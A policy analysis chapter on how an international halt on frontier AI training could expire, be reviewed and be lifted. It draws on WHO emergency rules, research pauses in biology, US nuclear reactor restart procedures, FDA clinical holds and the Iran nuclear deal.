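Release conditions can take years to meet, and some may never be met. Drafters who don't want a halt to depend entirely on them can add an expiry date or a fixed review period.

### Four kinds of clock

Under **automatic expiry**, the halt ends on a set date and nobody can renew it. Governments that still see a danger must impose a new halt. This reassures a country that fears being bound indefinitely, but it also lets a developer wait out the halt.

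For example, resuming early might be worth $100 million a month to Heron's developer. A monitor that meets the release condition would take eight months to build and cost $600 million. If the halt is certain to end after twelve months, the monitor saves only four months, worth $400 million, so the developer does better by waiting.

**Expiry unless renewed** makes waiting riskier. If the developer sees a 50% chance of one twelve-month renewal, the monitor saves ten months on average, which is worth $1 billion, and building it pays. In general, if a halt has *T* months left and members may renew it for *R* months with probability *r*, a safeguard that takes *m* months and costs *C* is worth building when

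$$v\,(T - m + rR) > C$$

where *v* is the value of each month saved. The developer can also spend its money on making *r* smaller. In the 40-member agreement where renewal takes 30 votes, it would need to win over only 11 governments.

**Mandatory review without expiry** requires members to discuss the halt by a certain date, as the whaling rule did, but the halt continues if they don't agree. Because the halt won't end just through the passage of time, a developer has good reason to work on safeguards if it believes members would accept them. If it expects them to refuse whatever it shows, it may instead try to persuade its government to leave the agreement.

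A **minimum waiting period** sets the earliest date on which a restriction can end. The 2023 open letter proposed a minimum of six months, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that neither Amodei nor Altman signed it. During this period, a developer gains nothing by rushing the evaluators or lobbying for an early restart. But if the restriction ends automatically when the period is over, the developer can just wait without improving anything.

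Drafters can combine these time limits, for instance by having a halt last at least 60 days and expire after a year unless members renew it. They can also give each restriction its own end date, as the negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal did.

### The three-month rule for health emergencies

During an international health emergency, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) issues temporary recommendations to governments on matters such as travel and vaccination. Under Article 15 of the International Health Regulations, these expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, which he can do for up to three months at a time. Renewal is easy because one official decides, after hearing from an expert committee. In the mpox emergency, the Director-General issued revised recommendations after the committee met on 25 February 2025 (WHO, *Third meeting of the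 International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*, 2025) and again after it met on 5 June (WHO, *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*, 2025).

Repeated renewals can make a three-month measure last for years. To prevent this, Article 15 bars temporary recommendations from continuing past the second World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states, after the emergency begins. WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020, so the limit was reached in May 2021. Yet two years later, WHO's *Statement on the fifteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023) still advised countries to follow temporary recommendations. The Director-General had issued new sets after committee meetings, apparently without counting them as extensions of the earlier ones. A cap on extensions in an AI agreement would need to count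 a near-identical replacement as an extension.

The emergency itself has no expiry date. The Director-General ended it in May 2023 because of the evidence, which WHO (2023) lists as falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high immunity in the population. The committee acknowledged that the virus might still evolve unpredictably, but advised moving to long-term management.

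Standing recommendations then replaced the temporary ones. The American Society of International Law's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains that the Regulations set no time limit on standing recommendations, so the Director-General chose one. The COVID-19 recommendations ran from 9 August 2023 to 30 April 2025, according to WHO's *Standing recommendations for COVID-19 issued by the Director-General* (2023).

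A three-month expiry period would be harder to operate for an AI halt than for WHO's recommendations, which are not binding, so a government that dislikes a renewal can ignore it. A government whose companies must stop training would have a strong reason to fight every renewal, and members might spend much of each quarter preparing for the next vote.

### Three pauses in biological research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One type would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and another would have put DNA from animal viruses into them. They set no end date, but asked scientists to wait until the hazards were better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the altered organisms from spreading.

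About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk, but that scientists should keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. NIH began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great.

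A pause in bird flu research did have an expiry date. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it. A WHO meeting in February recommended a longer pause. The researchers ended it on 23 January 2013, after 369 days.

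They ended it country by country. Scientists could resume where the authorities had settled the conditions for the work. The United States had not yet done so, so researchers who depended on US funding had to keep waiting. The US health department published its funding rules the following month. An AI halt that ended this way would give a head start to developers in whichever country wrote its rules first.

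The third pause began on 17 October 2014, after accidents at US government laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The number of projects affected is usually given as 21, although early reports put it at 18. NIH later let 10 of the 21 continue. Several of these adapted the MERS virus to infect mice, because researchers needed infected mice to test treatments.

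This pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a review of each proposed project before funding. By early 2019 the department had approved work in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories without announcing it. Separate decisions about individual projects had replaced a pause over a whole field, and outsiders found these decisions much harder to follow.

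All three pauses ended when somebody had written rules for doing the work more safely. Only one had a fixed length, and it lasted six times that long because the rules weren't ready. An agreement on an AI halt should therefore name who will write the rules for resuming training and set a deadline for finishing them.

But a deadline for that work may not be enough. On 5 May 2025, the day before a revised US review policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. His order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was complete. By July, NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might be affected. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy, and the suspension continued. Because the order set no end date for the suspension itself, researchers bore the consequences of the officials'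 delay.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes a minimum wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the cycle of AI improving AI from running out of control.

The comparison makes sense arithmetically. If a model needs *c* days to help build its successor and must first wait *w* days, each generation takes *c* + *w* days. When *c* is 180, a 90-day wait makes a generation 50% longer. If automation cut *c* to 30, the same wait would make it four times as long. Even if models could build their successors almost instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. A fixed wait therefore slows a fast cycle proportionally more than a slow one.

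This assumes that each model needs the one just before it. But a company could continue its research with older models during the wait, which may be one reason Lifland's group expects the rule to cause only about two months' delay. In September, according to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment. If that two-month estimate is right, the waiting period would provide at most a sixth of that time, and the rest would have to come from Amodei's other proposals.

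Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen it. She also notes that the rule came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. That seems a reason for a longer wait, but a company that waits 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, which helps explain why Amodei wants a law that also binds Anthropic's rivals.

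Amodei argues in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next one. This is true, but Anthropic's 14-day wait allows little outside scrutiny. METR and Redwood spent three weeks on their pilot review of OpenAI's safeguards, so a similar review would not finish in time. In 60 to 90 days, evaluators could complete such a review and the company could fix at least some of the problems they found. That would not be long enough if they found a danger nobody understood, as the bird flu researchers discovered with their own 60-day pause.

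The wait can be longer in such cases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes it as "extendable by a qualified agency" but mentions no maximum and no test the agency would have to apply. If the agency could extend the wait without limit, it could keep a finished model out of AI research indefinitely.

Freedom Bunker also quotes a critic, the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects the established companies to write the rules in their own favour. His complaint about officials is a good argument for limiting extensions. His concern about established companies is weaker here, because the wait would restrict the companies at the frontier but not smaller competitors.

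Other critics think the plan is far too lenient. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The ban would have no expiry date, so it would end only if the law were repealed.

Congress could limit extensions by using another part of Amodei's plan, the government's power to block dangerous training runs. The agency might get one extension of up to 90 days if it gave written reasons based on tests of that model. After that, it would have to release the model or meet the legal requirements for a halt. Without such a limit, officials could avoid those requirements by repeatedly extending the wait.

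### How far AI moves before the clock runs out

A fixed limit on computation weakens as training methods improve. The MIRI paper cites a fall of two thirds a year in the computation needed to reach a given capability, and the table applies that rate to five expiry or review periods.

| Clock | Length | Fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | 4% |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60 to 90 days | 17% to 24% |
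| WHO's temporary recommendations | Three months | 24% |
| The halt on models beyond Heron | 12 months | 67% |
| Reviews under the MIRI treaty | Three years | 96% |

A halt would probably slow these gains, because researchers could run fewer large experiments. Still, a compute limit could lose most of its effect between reviews if members review it only every three years, and much less if they review it every three months. Members could review the limit quarterly and vote on renewing the halt once a year, so that technical adjustments don't reopen the political argument.

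Product releases can come even faster. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Some may not count as significantly more capable under Amodei's rule, but if all four did, the fourth would have arrived before even a 60-day wait for the first had ended. Evaluators would then have to examine four models at once, with less time for each.

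## Restart approval in nuclear power and clinical trials

When an American nuclear reactor shuts down over a serious safety problem, or the government suspends a drug trial, the stop lasts until an official agrees that work can resume. Regulators in both fields have made this decision many times and have written down how they make it, which nobody has yet done for an AI halt.

### How an American reactor gets permission to restart

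The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, at first had no written rules for restarts. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down, partly because control room operators had been inattentive, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then reviewed how the NRC decided on restarts. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found the NRC's actions reasonable but recommended written criteria, including approval of the company's repair plan, inspections, an independent review of the NRC's own work, and public participation. The NRC issued guidelines covering all four in March 1990.

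The current procedure is chapter 0350 of the NRC's inspection manual, NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023). It has seven main steps:

1. The head of the NRC's regional office places the plant under the procedure, with the agreement of a senior official at headquarters, and appoints an oversight panel of NRC staff.
2. The panel reviews the plant's record over the past year and writes a restart checklist, which the regional head approves.
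3. The operator looks for the causes of the problem, checks how far it has spread and makes repairs. It also has outsiders assess its safety culture, meaning whether staff and managers put safety first.
4. Inspectors examine each item on the checklist, and the panel records why it considers the item resolved.
5. The panel holds public meetings, including one near the plant just before the decision.
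6. The panel recommends in writing whether to restart, and the regional head decides with the agreement of two senior officials. If the commission itself ordered the shutdown, its approval may also be necessary.
7. The panel keeps watching the plant for three to six months after the restart, or longer if it sees a need.

The NRC can add a new problem to the checklist during the shutdown only if it meets one of seven criteria. For example, an inspection finding qualifies if the NRC rates its risk as "white" or higher on a scale that runs from green to red. The NRC also tries to get the operator to agree to the list and any changes. These rules make it harder for an official to prolong a shutdown by inventing new demands, although one criterion is broad enough to cover any condition that leaves the NRC without assurance of safe operation.

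The chapter sets no deadline for the NRC's decision. If the panel is slow or its members disagree, the plant stays shut and the operator bears the cost.

A company that spends heavily on repairing one plant may neglect its others, so the NRC asks inspectors at those other plants to look for equipment that is becoming less reliable. An AI developer trying to meet a release condition might similarly take engineers away from monitoring the models it already sells, which a regulator could easily miss.

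### Davis-Besse, 2002 to 2004

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how the procedure works. In 2001 the NRC suspected that tubes passing through the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked, because tubes in similar reactors had. It drafted a shutdown order, then let the operator, FirstEnergy, keep the plant running until February 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that the NRC believed it needed nearly absolute proof of a leak to order a shutdown, and calls this a "Catch-22" because inspectors could get that proof only by shutting the plant down.

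Soon after the reactor closed, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The burden of proof then lay with FirstEnergy. The company agreed that it needed the NRC's approval to restart, as the Federal Register (2004) records. The NRC listed six commitments in a letter on 13 March 2002.

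The NRC set up its panel in April and issued the checklist in August. The panel updated the list three times, the last time in July 2003. The final version, in the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), has 31 items under seven headings. Some are narrow, such as whether debris could damage the emergency cooling pumps. Others concern the organisation, such as whether FirstEnergy reliably gave the NRC complete and accurate records.

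NRC staff never established exactly how the cavity formed. They considered FirstEnergy's explanation plausible, but too much physical evidence was missing for a firm conclusion. This uncertainty mattered less because FirstEnergy replaced the whole lid with an unused one from a cancelled plant in Michigan, and inspectors could check the new lid against an established engineering code.

FirstEnergy's staff were harder to assess. The company asked for approval to restart in November 2003, but a two-week inspection in December found numerous operator errors. According to the Associated Press' *Nuclear plant inspection shows continued operator errors*, none was a safety risk, but many were the same as in September, and the inspectors didn't think the plant was ready. A follow-up team watched operators around the clock and saw no significant problems, but in February 2004 the NRC was still worried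 about whether the improvements in safety culture would last.

Before recommending that the Davis-Besse plant restart, the panel asked NRC staff whether they had any concerns and added those concerns to the list of matters to resolve (Grobe, 2004, *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*). James Caldwell, the regional head, approved the restart on 8 March 2004, almost 25 months after the shutdown. The outage cost FirstEnergy about $600 million, according to the trade publication ISHN.

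The NRC approved the restart even though inspectors had still found weaknesses in the system for reporting and correcting faults. They judged the system good enough for a restart, and FirstEnergy promised further improvements. The NRC also ordered outside assessments of operations, engineering, the correction of faults and safety culture every year for five years. Separating the repairs needed before a restart from those that can wait prevents a long list of minor defects from keeping a plant shut. But the regulator then has to enforce the remaining promises after giving up its strongest means of pressure.

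*Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, reports that the plant shut down again a day after restarting because two valves didn't work, and that the valves had not been on the NRC's list of problems. A checklist drawn up after one failure will probably miss some unrelated faults. The staff noticed this fault during startup and stopped, which is a good argument for restarting slowly under observation.

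The NRC (2005) kept the special panel in place until May 2005, much longer than the usual three to six months, and ended it after more than a year of safe operation. The NRC also fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, then the largest fine in its history, partly because the company had deliberately given it inaccurate information about the reactor. Much of the evidence for any restart comes from the operator, so a regulator needs its own inspectors on site and penalties for false reports.

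### Three Mile Island Unit 1

The Davis-Besse panel held frequent public meetings, but nobody outside the NRC and FirstEnergy could question witnesses under oath before the restart. The campaign group NIRS sought a hearing on the restart, was refused one, and lost its appeal in August 2004, five months after the plant reopened. Opponents did get a hearing at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a quarter century earlier.

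The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 partly melted the core of Unit 2. The neighbouring Unit 1 was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owner to keep Unit 1 closed and decided that a licensing board should hold public hearings before any restart. The hearings began in October 1980, and local groups took part as parties to the case, so they could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses from the owner and the NRC.

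The hearings examined whether the equipment was safe and whether the owner's managers and operators were fit to run a reactor. After evidence emerged in 1981 that some operators had cheated on their licensing exams, the board reopened the case and appointed a special master to hear testimony about the cheating.

A residents' group also argued in court that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm a restart would cause to people nearby. An appeals court agreed in 1982, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in April 1983. The commissioners voted 4 to 1 in May 1985 to allow Unit 1 to restart, but another court challenge delayed the restart until 3 October, six and a half years after the accident.

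The courts were responsible for only part of that time. The owner also discovered extensive corrosion in the tubes of Unit 1's steam generators in 1981 and had to repair them. Formal hearings gave opponents a real chance to test the evidence, but they also helped keep a reactor that the accident had not damaged closed for years while other American reactors ran. An AI agreement could limit the delay by allowing one hearing, with a fixed timetable, confined to the release conditions. It would still have to specify who has standing to take part.

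### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Japan separates the technical decision on restarting a reactor from the local one. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata Prefecture, is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. It belongs to TEPCO, which also ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011. All seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had stopped by March 2012.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority found in December 2017 that Units 6 and 7 of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant met its new safety standards. In April 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant because of security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The ban effectively prevented a restart, although the problem was not with the reactors. The regulator lifted it in December 2023 after further inspections.

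TEPCO still needed the consent of Niigata's government. Japanese law doesn't give a governor a formal veto over a restart, but by convention power companies don't proceed without local agreement. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi gave his consent in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed him in December, two years after the regulator lifted its ban. TEPCO started Unit 6 on 21 January 2026 but began shutting it down the next day because of an alarm in the control rod system. It restarted the reactor on 9 February.

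Two separate decisions make sense because the regulator judges whether a reactor meets technical standards, while people in Niigata also have to consider evacuation routes and whether they trust TEPCO. Combining the two would let officials present a political choice as a scientific finding, or let politicians overrule a technical objection. But the second decision has no deadline or fixed test, so a company that has corrected every listed fault may still have to wait indefinitely.

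AI has no obvious equivalent of Niigata. People who live near a data centre bear only a small part of the risk from a model that could do harm anywhere, so it would make more sense for national parliaments to hold a right of consent. They could decide during the technical review whether to accept the remaining risk, which would avoid part of a delay like the two years Kashiwazaki-Kariwa spent waiting.

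### The clinical hold

Drug regulators work to tighter deadlines. In the United States, a sponsor (usually a drug company) must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug in people. The FDA can issue a *clinical hold*, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one that has started. During a suspension, the sponsor may not give the drug to new volunteers, and people already taking it must stop unless the FDA decides continuing is safer for them.

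The rules are in section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which lists the permitted grounds. The FDA can impose a hold at any phase of testing if:

- volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
- the doctors running the trial are not qualified
- the information given to those doctors is misleading or materially incomplete
- the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks

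The regulation also bars certain trials of treatments for life-threatening diseases from excluding people because they could have children. The FDA can also object to later and larger trials if their design clearly can't answer the question they are meant to answer.

Unless volunteers are in immediate danger, FDA staff first try to resolve the problem with the sponsor. If they can't, they impose a clinical hold, often by telephone, and must explain it in writing within 30 days. The sponsor then sends a *complete response*, which must address every issue in the FDA's letter. Within 30 days of receiving it, the FDA must lift the hold or give reasons for keeping it. A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration and take the dispute to more senior officials.

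If the FDA misses its 30-day deadline for replying, the hold continues. By contrast, a sponsor with a new application may begin its first trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA objects. The difference makes sense because a hold means that someone has already identified a specific problem.

Holds are fairly uncommon. In a one-year study published in 2016, Lapteva and Pariser found that the FDA had placed 125 of 1,410 new applications, about 9%, on hold. The regulation sets no maximum length for a hold, but if every trial under an application remains on hold for a year, the FDA may classify the application as inactive. This lets the FDA remove abandoned projects from its workload without declaring the drug safe or unsafe. A list of halted AI projects would need a similar category, or readers might assume that a regulator had refused to let a project resume when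 its developer had simply lost interest.

The FDA can also impose a partial hold, for instance by banning a high dose while allowing a lower one. An AI regulator could similarly stop one kind of reinforcement learning environment while the rest of a training run continues.

### Monitoring boards

Many large trials also have a data monitoring board, a small panel of independent doctors and statisticians who examine the results during the trial. Most trials are blinded, so neither the volunteers nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, but the board can see the results for each group. It advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor decides, but would find it hard to justify ignoring a warning.

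The board usually agrees on its stopping rules before it sees any data, because repeated checks produce false alarms. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the board would stop the trial if a result had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. The chance of stopping wrongly is 5% with one look at the data and about 14% with five equally spaced looks. Statisticians correct for this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks.

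An evaluator who repeatedly tests an AI model against a threshold would need a similar correction. The board's main advantage, a comparison group, is harder to copy. If there are ten heart attacks among volunteers on the drug and nine in a placebo group of similar size, the drug is probably not the cause. But when a model behaves dangerously during training, there is rarely an otherwise identical run to show which part of the training was responsible.

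### The AstraZeneca pause

Regulators can reach different decisions about the same event. AstraZeneca paused worldwide trials of its COVID-19 vaccine, developed with Oxford University, on 6 September 2020 after a volunteer in Britain developed an unexplained neurological illness. Britain's regulator allowed trials there to resume on 12 September, after independent experts reviewed the case. Brazil, South Africa and India followed within days, and Japan in early October. The FDA kept its hold until 23 October, 41 days after Britain restarted.

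The British and American regulators were considering the same volunteer's illness, but their situations differed. The volunteer and the original trial were in Britain, while the American trial had only just begun recruiting. The FDA reviewed safety data from the trials worldwide before letting the American trial continue. Nobody had established whether the vaccine caused the illness, so each regulator had to decide how much doubt to accept.

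The split did little damage, since restarting in Britain didn't make volunteers in Ohio less safe, and data from the countries that restarted early could help the others. If Britain let AI developers resume six weeks before the United States did, American companies would press their government to follow before it had finished its review. Countries in a shared halt could prevent this by agreeing that nobody restarts until every regulator is satisfied, but that would give the slowest regulator a veto. A joint review of a single file, followed by one decision, would be better if the governments could accept the result.

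The American trial's monitoring board later showed why it helps to have people outside the company who know the data. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective. The board objected that the company might have used outdated information, and a US government health institute made the objection public within a day. AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76% on 25 March. The difference was small, but few people outside the company and the board could have known about it. An evaluator embedded at an AI company would need a similar way to correct a misleading claim that a release condition had been met.

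### What an AI halt could borrow

The most useful practice to borrow is a list of named deficiencies. The FDA uses its letter and the NRC its checklist to tell a company what it has to fix, whereas Anthropic had no such list when the government restricted Fable 5. An AI panel should issue one within days of the trigger finding and apply fixed criteria to any additions. It could also ask its own staff for objections before deciding, as the Davis-Besse panel did. A developer that meets every item should be entitled to a prompt decision. Because the list will miss some faults, the panel should still be able to refuse a restart, but only if it identifies a specific new danger.

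The regulator should have to meet deadlines too. The FDA's 30 days would probably be enough for an AI panel to review a well-prepared safety case, since the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring took three weeks. A missed deadline shouldn't restart training automatically, since the panel might be slow because the evidence is difficult. It could instead send the case to a higher body and require the panel to publish its reasons for the delay. The review period should start only when the developer has answered every point, as it does at the FDA, so that a company can't submit half its evidence and then complain about a missed deadline.

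A restart can also come in stages. Davis-Besse started up under continuous observation, then spent more than a year under its special panel. An AI developer could likewise resume with inspectors present. The restart decision should state when this extra oversight will end, as the NRC's procedure does. Otherwise, the oversight may become permanent or meaningless. Some measurements will be unreliable at first. The NRC warns that several of its performance indicators are invalid until a restarted plant has produced enough new data, so it adds inspections in the meantime.

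Other parts of these systems depend on knowledge that AI researchers don't have. The NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. It overlooked the danger at Davis-Besse, but once it saw the cavity, it knew which other parts to inspect. Trial doctors have decades of experience with side effects. AI researchers can't yet say reliably why a model deceives its developer or which training change would stop it. They also can't replace the faulty part with one built to an established code, and retraining produces a new model that may have different faults. A long checklist for restarting AI training could therefore look as rigorous as the NRC's but rest on much weaker science.

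Both systems also usually involve one company and one regulator. When Davis-Besse closed, other plants supplied electricity, so the NRC could take two years without causing a shortage. An AI halt would stop several rivals in several countries at once, and a delay of that length would be far more disruptive. Someone would also have to decide what each company has to fix.

Three Mile Island Unit 1 is the closest precedent for that problem, because its operator had to show that it was safe after an accident in a different reactor. The NRC had some justification for requiring this, since the same company ran both units and weaknesses in its management and training might have affected both. An AI panel could apply this reasoning to developers that didn't train the model behind the finding that triggered the halt. If the danger comes from a method they all use, each should have to show that its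 own safeguards work. If it comes from one company's careless security, its rivals should be able to resume as soon as inspectors confirm that they don't share the fault.

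## Relief tied to verification in the Iran nuclear deal

The NRC and the FDA can give orders to the companies they regulate. Nobody has that authority over rival governments, so countries that shared an AI halt would have to agree beforehand on how to end it. Iran and six world powers made this kind of agreement in their 2015 nuclear deal, which specified which restrictions would end, on what evidence, and how they could return.

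Iran negotiated the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in Vienna with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Other governments suspected Iran of seeking a nuclear weapon, which it denies, and had imposed sanctions on its banks, oil trade and arms purchases. In the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties agreed to end their nuclear-related sanctions.

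The main sanctions ended once inspectors had verified that Iran had taken a list of steps, so they are a closer parallel to a halt with release conditions than the limits on Iran's programme, which were due to expire by date. The deal barred Iran for 15 years from enriching uranium above 3.67% (full text in The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal*, 2015). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Many power reactors need between 3% and 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%.

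### Four dates

| Stage | What set the date | What was due to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed the deal | Governments prepare the legal acts that will end sanctions |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Inspectors' report that Iran had taken the listed steps | Earlier UN sanctions end, along with the main EU and US economic sanctions |
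| Transition Day, 18 October 2023 | Eight years after Adoption Day, or an earlier finding that all Iran's nuclear material is in peaceful use | The EU ends most of its remaining nuclear sanctions, and the US government seeks repeal of its sanctions laws |
| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless the old UN sanctions have returned | The Security Council resolution behind the deal ends |

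Neither Iran nor Western governments wanted to act on the other's promise, whether by dismantling equipment or by lifting sanctions. The steps taken on Adoption Day solved this problem. Under the deal's implementation plan, EEAS's *Annex V*, the EU adopted a regulation ending its main economic sanctions, and the US president issued waivers of American ones. Both would take effect only on Implementation Day.

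Implementation Day had no fixed date, so Iran could bring relief forward by working faster, and it finished in 90 days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, then sent its report to the Security Council. The report immediately ended the sanctions under all the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme (Rockwood 2016). The Council did not vote again because it had already decided that the report would have this effect.

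Under the deal, Transition Day would come on a fixed date or when the IAEA reached a required finding, whichever was earlier. Iran could get relief sooner by satisfying the inspectors, but relief was due eventually even if it never did. The IAEA did not reach the finding, so Transition Day fell on what Arent Fox's *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018) gives as the latest possible date. By then Iran was far over the deal's limits. The UN's restrictions on Iranian missiles lapsed automatically that day, but the EU and Britain refused to end their own sanctions, which remained in force unless they acted.

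### Who certified and who decided

The IAEA certified facts, and governments had agreed what would follow from them. Its report, IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), runs to five pages and goes through the required steps under 11 headings. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had:

- no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms
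- no more than 5,060 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) installed at its main plant at Natanz
- no nuclear material at Fordow, its other enrichment plant
- removed the core vessel of its unfinished Arak reactor and filled the openings with concrete

The report did not assess whether Iran deserved relief or could be trusted. Leaving out those judgments protected the inspectors from pressure over sanctions policy and made it hard for governments to add demands at the last minute. The report had automatic legal effect, unlike the whaling scientists' method for setting catch limits.

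Inspectors only had to count because negotiators had already made the difficult judgment. The negotiators set the limits so that Iran would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb. Critics of the deal could argue that a year was too short without disputing the inspectors' results.

US sanctions relief was less secure than the UN's. The US government promised to seek repeal of its sanctions laws, but not until Transition Day, eight years after the deal took effect. Before then, the laws remained in place and the relief depended on waivers, so a later president could restore the sanctions without asking Congress.

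### The file on past weapons work

Before Implementation Day, governments also had to decide what to do about Iran's possible past work on a nuclear weapon. In 2011 the IAEA had listed 12 areas in which such work might have taken place. On the day the negotiators finished the deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a separate road map with a deadline for each step. Iran sent its explanations in August, inspectors asked their questions in September, and the agency reported on 2 December.

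The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a bomb, and that it modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. The work didn't go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The agency had no credible indications of any such work after 2009.

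Some questions about the Parchin military site stayed open. Satellite images showed a large cylinder there in 2000, possibly a chamber for testing explosives, but it was gone by the time inspectors got in. Iran maintained that the building there had always stored chemicals for making explosives, yet the inspectors' samples contained no trace of those chemicals. After the inspectors first requested access in 2012, Iran refurbished the building, demolished five others and scraped the ground around them, which "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

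On 15 December 2015 the 35 countries on the IAEA's board closed the matter anyway. In their resolution they gave a procedural reason, noting that Iran and the agency had completed every activity in the road map on schedule and that this "closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, nevertheless claimed the resolution showed that the programme was peaceful.

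Critics thought the board had put the deal ahead of establishing the truth. The Wisconsin Project objected in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* that for most of the 12 areas the agency had merely repeated its 2011 evidence. A news report reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran* (2015) described the board as choosing to support the deal with Iran "rather than dwell on its past actions". In a statement published by the IAEA, its head, Yukiya Amano, defended his assessment as "factual, technically sound and balanced".

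Amano and the critics could both be right, because they were talking about different decisions. The assessment was a finding, and its awkward passages suggest that the agency wrote it honestly. The decision to close the file looks much more like a bargain, because the six powers had committed in July, five months before anyone had read the assessment, to propose a resolution "with a view to closing the issue". According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work*, the US secretary of state, John Kerry, stressed that closing the file would not prevent future investigations.

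The bargain removed an obstacle to the deal without settling the argument over Iran's past weapons work. On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister presented a captured Iranian archive as proof that Iran had lied about that work. The IAEA (2018) responded the next day by restating its 2015 assessment. A week later President Trump cited the archive when he announced that the United States was leaving the deal. Governments ending an AI halt could also have to choose between resolving a suspicion that a developer hid an illegal training run and dropping the matter to get a restart. If they drop it, they should at least record that the question is unresolved.

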